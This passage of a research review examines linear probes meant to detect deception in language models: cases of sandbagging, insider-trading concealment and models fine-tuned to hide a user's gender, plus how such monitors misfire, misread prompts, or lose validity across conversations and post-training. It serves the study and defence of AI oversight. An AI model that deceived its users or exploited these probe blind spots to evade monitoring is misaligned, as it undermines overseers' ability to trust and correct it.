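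*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence that the descriptions contain more than what was in the prompt. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to infer an essay writer's native language, either from the English text or from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. Across this and similar tests, it did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 ways of asking. If the descriptions only recovered the prompt, the model should not have done better with them than with the prompt itself.

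The writer's native language can be inferred from the essay's text, so the descriptions may make a percept explicit without revealing stored knowledge about the writer. The describing model also received extra training, while the model that read the essays had only a prompt. Training a model to describe the essays themselves would make the comparison fairer.

Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on inputs to which the target and the verbalizer respond differently, and knowledge conflicts would provide such inputs. On half of the prompts, the target would follow its stored knowledge and the verbalizer, given the text, would follow the prompt. On the other half, the target would follow the prompt and the verbalizer would follow its stored knowledge. The verbalizer would be asked which answer the target is about to give. It would always be wrong if it reported its own choice, and right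 half the time if it always named the true capital. To be right more than half the time, it would have to use the target's activity.

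## Lie detectors: words about deception, known falsehood or intent

A language model that has "Paris" stored may answer "London" because it is trying to mislead the user. Developers would like to catch this with a probe, since a good lie reads like an honest answer and a monitor that sees only the text may miss it. But a probe trained to detect deception could be reading any of three things:

- Text about deception, which is a percept. A user asks about a fraud trial, and the model accurately describes how the defendant lied to investors.
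- A statement that contradicts what the model has stored, which depends on memory. A teacher asks for a false item for a true-or-false quiz, and the model writes "The Moon is larger than the Earth".
- An intention to deceive, which is a plan. A buyer asks a model that is selling a car whether the car has been in an accident. To hide a crash, the model replies that the car passed its inspection last month, which is true.

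A monitor that detected text about deception would wrongly flag honest answers about crime. One that detected known falsehoods would flag deliberately wrong quiz answers that aren't meant to deceive anyone, and would miss a seller who misleads a buyer about a car using only true statements.

Many of the tests below define lying as asserting something the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. The model's belief here means whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. The reply about the car isn't a lie by this definition.

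### One sentence under two instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training pairs. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person doing so. The experimenters write the same answer for the model after both prompts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They then train a logistic regression to predict from the model's activity which instruction preceded the answer.

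The experimenters leave out the last five tokens of each answer, so the probe learns from activity at words like "The blue whale is the", before the sentence is true or false.

Because the statement is the same under both instructions, a probe can't predict the label from whether the statement is false. But the pairs don't separate the words of the instruction from any intention that the instruction creates. Every "deceptive" example has a prompt about deception, so the percept and the plan have the same label, as the stimulus and the response do in task A.

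Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on different material, including scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie, an agent concealed insider trading, or a model deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). Researchers often report such results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe scored above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. When they tested a probe built the same way on a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.518 on sandbagging.

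A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of deceptive answers in the role-play scenarios, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe judges an answer by its average score over tokens, but the code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled over all answers. The probe caught 73.2% with the corrected threshold. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, and would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

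The probe also flagged completely honest answers as deceptive. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 paper as a case of a probe responding to scenarios related to deception, which would mean it was reading a percept. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, even though the model's prompt allowed it to downplay problems with the 737 MAX.

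Natarajan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such probes detect intent. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and the facts only 2.5%. But the instructions also contain the training text's mentions of deception, so a probe that detected those mentions rather than intent would depend on the instructions just as much.

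### Two answers under one persona

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the answer from the prompt. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could tell these answers apart from the prompt alone. They therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt, so that only the answer differed.

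In another test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, a prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" as more honest than "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training examples for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona's prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
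| Same fact after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Reply to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive instructions (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat (Marks and Tegmark; Bürger) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
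| The same facts, plus correct answers that break an instruction (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first three rows were trained on prompts that revealed the label, and they lost accuracy when both answers followed the same prompt. The training prompts in the last three rows did not reveal the label, and accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the first three probes depended on the prompt or on the state it produced, though the two groups' training data also differed in other ways.

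This isn't evidence that the probes respond only to words about deception, because a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" contains no such words, yet the probe in the first row scored 0.862 with each answer after its own prompt. It may respond to role-play in general, which would also explain the false alarms on fiction. Its fall to 0.438 when the persona was the same for both answers shows that it does not reliably read known falsehood, but doesn't rule out that it reads intent. The experimenters supplied both answers, so a probe that read only the persona's intention should have scored near chance.

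The last column suggests that disobedience, which is outside the three readings, also affects the scores. Every earlier probe in the table ranked the wrong answers above the correct ones, apparently treating disobedience as dishonesty. The new probe's perfect score is unsurprising because its training data included correct answers that broke instructions. But disobedience can't fully explain the losses under the persona's prompt, where the true answer also went against the instruction, because Cundy and Gleave's probe had the strongest bias against disobedient answers and still scored 0.901 there.

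### Seven kinds of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test which detectors transfer. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, in seven datasets. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, probes trained on instruction pairs were near chance on most of the datasets. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall, but it could not detect lies about the answering model's own knowledge, which cannot be determined from the transcripts alone.

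Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several probes on four of the datasets with Mistral-Small-24B. The table gives AUROCs at layers one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model. For the upper bound, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in "No" as the answer, then trained a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

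| Dataset | The lie | Linear probe | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing game | On instruction, the model tries to convince the user of something untrue about itself | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender secret | A model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
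| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The upper bounds show that linear probes can separate lies from honest answers within each dataset, but the probes may be separating them by topic. The probe's success on the convincing game could come from the instruction in the prompt, since its training data also used instructions to deceive. Nobody has tested that explanation on this dataset.

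The low score on harm-pressure choice may partly reflect bad labels. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama-3.3-70B's samples, and that model disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. The checking model can be wrong too, but where the key is wrong, an answer labeled a lie may be honest and correct.

### The same denial, honest or not

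The linear probe scored far below chance on the knowledge reports, where Al Zami and colleagues found that lies and honest answers usually differ in wording. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies denied knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A detector that checked only whether the reply was a denial would have an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that scores "I do not know" as honest would rank most of the lies as honest. That would explain the below-chance scores, though nobody has tested this directly.

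The result also depends on the layer. A probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on instruction pairs scored 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.936 at layer 40. The layer-40 probe still flagged none of the 139 lies at the usual threshold, so a probe that ranks lies well may still fail to detect them.

To rule out differences in wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama's replies included 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They tested directions that separated the model's activity when it played deceptive characters from its activity when it played honest ones. These directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733. Random directions can score this high because the questions that led to lies differ from those that led to honest denials.

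The experimenters also built a direction for stored knowledge, using a kind of localizer. An AI assistant wrote 60 questions the model could answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. The experimenters put the same denials after both sets and subtracted the average activity for the unanswerable questions from that for the answerable ones. The table gives AUROCs for telling lies from honest denials with matched wording.

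| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper edge of the random range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

On Llama and Mistral, a direction trained without any lies can pick out false denials, so it need not represent an intention to hide the answer. It probably detects whether the model has an answer. The Gemma result rests on only 34 lies. The two sets of training questions differ in topic and form, and a classifier that saw only the text told them apart 95% of the time. However, a second set of better-matched questions gave nearly the same direction and the same result on Llama.

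### Newer models and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested Goldowsky-Dill's method on models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Their new test set, Varied Deception, pairs trivia questions with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it passes, was between 0.64 and 0.95 and tended to be higher on more capable models. However, the prompts predict the labels perfectly, so a probe that detected the instruction rather than the lie would also score well.

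They also fine-tuned Qwen models to hide information, including one that hid its belief that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French for her, but said no when she asked whether it knew her gender. Checks like the translation are needed because fine-tuning may teach a model to repeat a false sentence by reflex, or change what it believes, and in either case there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing models trained to lie and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs their lies were supposed to contradict.

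On the fine-tuned models, the probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from the threshold.

To test whether fine-tuning was the cause, they gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt. The probe still scored 0.5. The same prompt came before both the lies about gender and the honest answers about things like age or hair colour, so detecting the prompt could not help the probe tell them apart. Reliance on instructions in Varied Deception could explain the probe's collapse, but this is a conjecture because the kind of lie also changed.

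By contrast, the probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" scored 0.85 when the secret was in the prompt and did worse on the fine-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the drop.

A simple alternative to using a probe is to ask the model to classify its own statements as truthful or not. In tests by Anthropic, this gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even though some of the lies came from fine-tuning. The best method tried reached only 0.88.

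### Why a truth probe need not track belief

Known falsehood seems easier to detect than intent, because researchers can train a probe on true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed how such a probe can fail. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA-30B, training on statements about topics such as cities and inventions and testing on scientific facts. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same method was right only 37% to 41% of the time. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

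Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some property that correlates with truth in the training set but not elsewhere. They say more training on negation would probably help, but the probes could then learn another such property. The labels also record what is true, not what the model believes, so even a probe that matched them perfectly might not read the model's beliefs.

Their argument is about measurement. They reject several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and point out that a system may need to track the truth to achieve other goals.

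Bürger and colleagues (2024) addressed the negation problem with a probe that gives truth and polarity (whether a statement is negated) separate directions. An example shows why this can help. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose two units have activity (t, 2tp). If the training set has only plain statements, the activity is (t, 2t), and a probe learns weights of (1, 2). Its score is t + 4tp, which equals 5t for plain statements and −3t for negated ones, so it gets every negation wrong. If the training set has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the second unit no longer predicts truth, and the probe learns weights of (1, 0).

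This fixes one failure but does not produce a lie detector. Moustafa and colleagues' version of this probe averaged 0.48 on the four Liars' Bench datasets, against 0.47 for ordinary logistic regression. The version that uses true and false facts in a chat did well on von Klinski and colleagues' personas, but scored only 0.105 when telling the truth broke an instruction.

Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe is a stronger reply, because removing two such correlates from the training data improved results on personas that the training data did not contain. It also supports Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the tests for specific correlates, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt, so some other correlate was probably at work. (The direction for truth can even reverse during a conversation.)

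Another reply is to look for consistency instead of using truth labels, for example by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that a method of this kind also failed to generalize. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that many structures inside a model are likely to meet such a requirement, so it also requires accuracy, uniformity across subjects and use by the model. The last is a causal condition, like the one in the definition of a plan.

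### Misleading without a falsehood

A probe for intent to deceive should detect answers that are true but misleading. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote a lie, an honest answer and a misleading answer to each of 97 questions. For example, the misleading answer about what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

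On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on isolated true and false statements flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading answers and 23% of the honest ones. When Berger trained and tested the probe on short dialogues, with a question before each statement, it again flagged 84% of the lies, but 74% of the misleading answers and 7% of the honest ones. Misleading answers were also easier to catch in dialogues on the other two models.

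The dialogue probe may have learned to detect deceptiveness, or it may have learned to detect answers that don't fit their questions. Berger supplied the answers in this test without telling the models to deceive, so there may have been no intent to deceive for the probe to detect. Adding honest but irrelevant answers would help show which it learned.

### Contrast sets for the three readings

Several kinds of answer would separate the readings more directly. The table shows what a pure probe of each type should do.

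| Answer | Probe for text about deception | Probe for known falsehood | Probe for intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest account of a fraud | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| False statement made in error | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| False item for a quiz | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| True answer chosen to mislead | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Lie in a conversation that never mentions deception | Pass | Flag | Flag |

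Statements made in error would test whether a probe tracks what the model believes or what is true. If a model has stored a wrong date and gives it sincerely, a probe that flags the answer as a lie is tracking truth rather than the model's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the models got wrong, as did Cooney and colleagues for Varied Deception, so neither test can distinguish the two.

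True answers chosen to mislead are harder to collect, because an instruction to mislead would put deception back into the prompt. One could give a model many situations that offer a similar reason to deceive but don't mention deception, then compare the cases where it misleads the user with the cases where it doesn't. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes training probes on deception with and without an instruction, and testing each probe on the other kind. It reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always go together.

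Steering can test whether a direction helps to cause deception. Al Zami and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B 27 role-play scenarios with an unfavourable fact to hide, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it disclosed the fact. Without steering, the average was 0.48. Adding the direction of a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions changed the average by −0.09, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.04, so the experiment didn't establish an effect. A direction from deceptive and honest characters reduced the average to 0.20, but the answers also took on the characters' manner, so the drop could come from a change in speaking style rather than in any plan to deceive.

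## Probes whose meaning changes during a conversation or with training

A lie-detection probe that works on single questions may fail during a long conversation or on the next version of the model. The representation may be non-stationary, meaning that different activity carries the same content at different times or in different contexts. Or the probe may have been reading something other than lying all along. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for factual answers whose results reversed after a few exchanges, but only on some topics.

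### A probe for factual answers

Lampinen and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They collected general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They attached "Yes" to each question in one run and "No" in another, and recorded the model's activity at that word. This let them see how the model represents wrong answers that it would not give by itself. They trained a logistic regression to tell factual answers from non-factual ones using 90% of the questions, and tested it on the rest.

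They summarized the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score when answer a follows question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other one. Suppose the probe scores "No" at +3 and "Yes" at −2 on the question about sound. That question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and +2, the question adds −3 instead.

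The probe's offset b appears in both scores and cancels out, so a conversation that lowered all scores equally could not make the margin negative. The margin therefore avoids the problem of a misplaced threshold, which can distort other cross-task tests. But the margin is a sum, so a few strongly reversed questions can outweigh many unchanged ones.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first trained the probe on questions with no preceding conversation. They then tested it after a short exchange in which the user declares that it is opposite day and the model gives two false answers, including that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The margin shrank after the user's declaration and became negative after the false answers. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

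Without a conversation, the factual answer is also the answer an assistant is expected to give, so the two have the same label, as in task A. On opposite day the two answers differ, and Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The first probe may therefore have been detecting the expected answer rather than the factual one.

To remove this confound, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling them by the facts. The expected answer was then right without the prompt and wrong with it, so it no longer predicted the label.

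### Conversations that reverse some facts and not others

Lampinen and colleagues tested the new probe on two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. They replayed each conversation as if Gemma had written the model's part, and added test questions at different points.

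The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. For example, after the conversation about consciousness, the probe tended to rate claims to have subjective experiences as more factual than denials. Gemma's own answers changed on the same topics:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
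| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

People may dispute the right answers about a model's consciousness, but the chakras questions are less open to that objection.

The experimenters also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as similar as possible. The results were much the same, so the reversal did not depend on replaying another model's words.

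In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. The margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The reversal in the conversation about chakras was also partly undone after one more exchange, in which the user mentioned an evaluation and the model criticized its earlier answers. The margin moved back towards the facts but did not become positive.

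Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed after Gemma's side of the conversation contained a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. It changed more after a story about a language model becoming conscious.

The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion-parameter one, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context, so this result doesn't show that its factuality direction is more dependable.

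Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering with a different direction, fitted just before the answer. Adding it made the model more likely to answer "yes" with no conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but less likely after the chakras conversation. A steering vector that works in one long conversation therefore may not work in another. The experiment doesn't test whether the factuality direction influences the answers, because it used a different direction at a different token.

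### Changed belief, role play or another signal

The conversation may have changed the model's beliefs. The argument between two copies of the model is evidence against this, because the margin changed with the speaker. The replayed conversations are weaker evidence, because the model could be persuaded by text it did not write.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is role-playing, so the activity reflects what is true for the character it is currently playing. This fits both the argument and the weak effect of stories, in which the model narrates events without speaking as a character. It doesn't settle whether the model also represents the facts along another direction.

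Another possibility is that the new probe never read factuality, despite the opposite-day training. To answer wrongly on opposite day, a network could first work out its ordinary answer and then invert it. If one unit carried the ordinary answer, it would match the facts with or without the opposite-day prompt, so a probe could rely on that unit and score perfectly in training. In the chakras conversation, the ordinary answer about sound would still be factual, but the ordinary answer about chakras would be the one the character would give. The probe would reverse on chakras and stay correct on general facts, as the real one did.

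One result doesn't fully fit this explanation. After the model criticized its earlier answers, the margin for general facts also fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. If the probe read only which answer the model would give, the margin should not have changed. The activity might also have carried the model's confidence, which Lampinen and colleagues suggest may have fallen.

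The explanations differ in what a failed cross-task test would show:

| Explanation | Why the probe disagrees with the labels | What the failure shows about the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The belief changed | The labels give the facts, but the probe reads what the model now believes | The code for belief may be the same |
| The role changed | The probe reads what is true for the current character | All characters may share a code, and knowledge of the facts may be elsewhere |
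| The probe never read factuality | It reads something that no longer matches the facts | Nothing about a code for factuality |
| The code reversed | The network represents the same fact with the opposite sign | The two contexts use different codes |

Only the last explanation supports the usual conclusion that the code has changed. The probe's scores for general facts kept their sign in the same conversations, so if the code reversed, it did so only for certain topics.

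Retraining the probe on questions about chakras at the end of the conversation would not distinguish between these explanations. A negative margin means the activity still separates right answers from wrong ones on balance, so a retrained probe could succeed by reversing its sign.

A better test would train one probe on general and topic questions from several conversations, with all labels based on the facts, and then evaluate it on a new conversation. Because the two kinds of question have opposite signs along the old direction, the probe would need a direction along which their signs match. If it worked in the new conversation, that would be evidence that the model represents the facts separately from its role.

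### From one version of a model to the next

During a conversation, a language model's weights stay fixed and only its input changes. Training changes the weights, so the same input can produce different activity afterward. Developers usually turn a base model, which has learned to predict text, into an assistant through further training, called post-training. If a probe trained on the base model still worked on the assistant, researchers would not have to collect labels again and retrain the probe.

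Post-training changes some directions more than others. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models, mainly from the Llama and Mistral families. The direction that separates true from false statements was similar in both versions, and steering with it worked across versions. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed between versions. The post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had limited effect in the post-trained model. This may be because models learn to distinguish true statements from false ones before post-training, but learn to refuse during it.

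A direction can also rotate quite far without making a probe useless. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to tell unsafe requests, such as how to kill a person, from safe ones with similar alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos applied each probe, without retraining, to a chat model and a reasoning model built from the same base. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Larger rotations did not predict larger drops in AUROC.

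A calculation shows why the losses were small. Let d′ be the distance between the average scores for the two labels, in units of the scores' spread. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), and a rotation by θ multiplies d′ by cos θ. A probe trained on the reasoning model built from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.930, or a d′ of 2.09. A rotation of 35° would reduce d′ to 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886. The transferred probe scored slightly higher, at 0.897, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions to which the probe gives no weight.

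Comparing a transferred probe's score with its score on the base model understates the loss. The same Llama probe scored 0.908 on its own base model and only 0.011 less on the successor, but a probe trained on the successor scored 0.033 more than the transferred one. In all eight pairs of models, the successor's own probe scored higher than the transferred probe, by 0.006 to 0.033.

The probes' threshold transferred less well than their ranking, a problem that the AUROC alone would not reveal. The probes falsely flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

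### Reading the text and forming the answer

Whether a probe transfers between a base model and its post-trained version also depends on where in the prompt it reads activity. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six base models and their post-trained versions as they judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes on activity at the words of the text lost an average of at most 0.15 in d′ when transferred between versions. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

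This suggests that post-training changes the activity that leads to an answer more than the activity that represents the text. Ceiling effects explain part of the contrast, because many of the text probes had perfect scores and could get worse without their scores falling. But on short chat messages, where most scores had room to fall, the largest loss was only 0.16.

Laubrock's results on negated statements show that fine-tuning can also reverse the outcome of a cross-task test. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes trained on simple statements about cities and countries had the wrong sign on negated ones, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43 respectively. Laubrock suggests that these probes detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, newly trained probes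 had the right sign, with d′ values of +0.69 and +3.05.

The base models also encoded whether the negated statements were true, since probes trained on those statements scored perfectly. Further training changed whether simple and negated statements shared a direction that a probe could learn from simple statements alone. A truth probe's failure on negation, like the one Levinstein and Herrmann found, may therefore apply only to the version of the model that was tested.

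Fine-tuning sometimes changed the representation of the text. Laubrock replaced activity at the statement's words in the OLMo 2 base model with activity from its fine-tuned version. At layer 12, this alone produced 82% of the improvement in the base model's answers. In Apertus, the same kind of replacement produced at most 23% at any layer tested.

A probe can even keep working through much of a model's original training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. One design, trained on a version saved after 200,000 steps, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version. Another design's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The paper attributes the first result to a relationship that does not depend on particular weights. But questions that are hard for an early version are often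 hard for a later one, so the probe may have been detecting how hard the question was.

Researchers sometimes use a fixed probe to measure how training has changed a model's beliefs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes fitting a truth probe to an unmodified model and applying it to fine-tuned versions. If the probe's score drops, either the beliefs or the direction that encodes them may have changed. Giving the model tasks that depend on the belief, as Cooney and colleagues did with feminine forms in French, would help to tell which changed.

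### Drift in the mouse brain

Neurons can change what they represent even when an animal's task and performance stay the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice had already learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, turning left after white walls and right after black ones, and they performed the task almost perfectly.

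On any one day, about 29% of active neurons predicted the type of trial, but only about 2% of neurons did so on every day they could be identified. A decoder trained on one day became less accurate on later days but stayed above chance for weeks. The region seemed necessary for the task, because suppressing activity there in other mice reduced their accuracy from about 85% to just above chance.

The old decoder kept some accuracy because most of the changing neurons gained or lost a preference, while only about 5% switched to the opposite one. In the earlier four-neuron model, the old probe still scores 84% if two neurons lose their signal but keep their noise, but it falls to chance if the same two reverse their preferences.

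On correct trials, each wall colour always went with the same turn, so this decoder could not distinguish a percept or memory of the walls from a plan to turn. The neurons with the most stable activity predicted the trial type poorly until the mouse approached the turn, then predicted it well across days. An old decoder might therefore still detect the turn after it had stopped detecting the wall colour. An experimenter who did not test the decoder until weeks after training it could mistake a mixed signal for a purely motor one.

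Some apparent drift may come from behaviour, such as changes in how an animal samples the same stimulus (*Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*). Driscoll and colleagues, however, found that differences in the mice's behaviour explained little of the change in their recordings. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports that the same neuron can respond stably to one kind of stimulus while its response to natural scenes changes. A probe can likewise be reliable for one kind of content and fail for another in the same network, as with the general and topic questions in Gemma.

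More recently, researchers have recorded from larger areas and studied how the changes happen. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed more than 110,000 neurons in four regions over 47 days. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift did not follow the pattern expected from many small, random changes. If small groups of neurons change abruptly instead, a decoder can adjust only those neurons' weights.

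### What a remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to refit the probe in each context. Separate probes can show that the content is readable in every context, but they don't test whether the contexts share a code. Refitting at the end of the chakras conversation, for example, could give a high score while hiding the reversal. Refitting also requires new labels, and someone must decide whether those should follow the facts, the model's belief or its current role.

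Refitting can still measure how much a code has changed if the experimenter penalizes changes to the probe. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, did this with Driscoll and colleagues' recordings. They fitted a decoder for each day while minimizing

total decoding error + λ × total change in weights between days

λ controls how much the decoder can differ between days, from a separate decoder for each day when λ is zero to a single decoder for all days when it is very large. Changing the weights by about 12% to 25% per session was enough to match the separate daily decoders. Knowing the size of this adjustment is more informative than knowing only that refitting worked.

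Training one probe across several contexts avoids repeated refitting but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Rule and colleagues found that a single decoder trained on many days worked, but less well than decoders trained on each day separately. It still did better than they expected from random drift, so part of the neural code stayed usable despite the changes.

A probe trained on two contexts can succeed even if their codes are completely separate. Suppose the labels differ along one direction in the first context and along another at right angles in the second, with the averages four standard deviations apart in both:

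| Probe | Accuracy in the first context | Accuracy in the second context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the first context | 98% | 50% |
| Trained on the second context | 50% | 98% |
| Trained on both | 92% | 92% |

The combined probe points halfway between the two directions. It scores 92%, so one set of weights can work in both contexts, even though a probe trained in one would not transfer to the other. To test whether a code extends beyond the training contexts, the experimenter has to hold out at least one context from training.

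A third remedy is to align the spaces before applying the probe, as Lei and colleagues did for successive steps in recurrent networks. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) does this between language models by measuring how similar each activation is to those for a set of reference texts, called anchors. If all the activations rotate together, these similarities stay the same, so a probe that uses them can keep working.

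With this method, a probe developed on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of 94.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 96.0% for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance, though even the smaller model's own probe reached only 68.2%. When the experimenters fine-tuned the models on refusals, the transferred probes lost only about one point, less than the models' own probes lost.

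Alignment still requires matched examples, and it tests whether two networks arrange those examples similarly rather than whether they use the same direction. It also might not correct the reversal in Gemma. The sign stayed the same for general facts but flipped for facts about chakras, so an alignment based on general facts would change little.

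## What a transformer changes about the test

The experiments on people, monkeys and rats relied on facts that the experimenters seldom needed to mention. A light that has gone out can no longer be seen, a movement is different from a sight, and the motor cortex is in roughly the same place in everyone. Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, have no equivalent of these facts.

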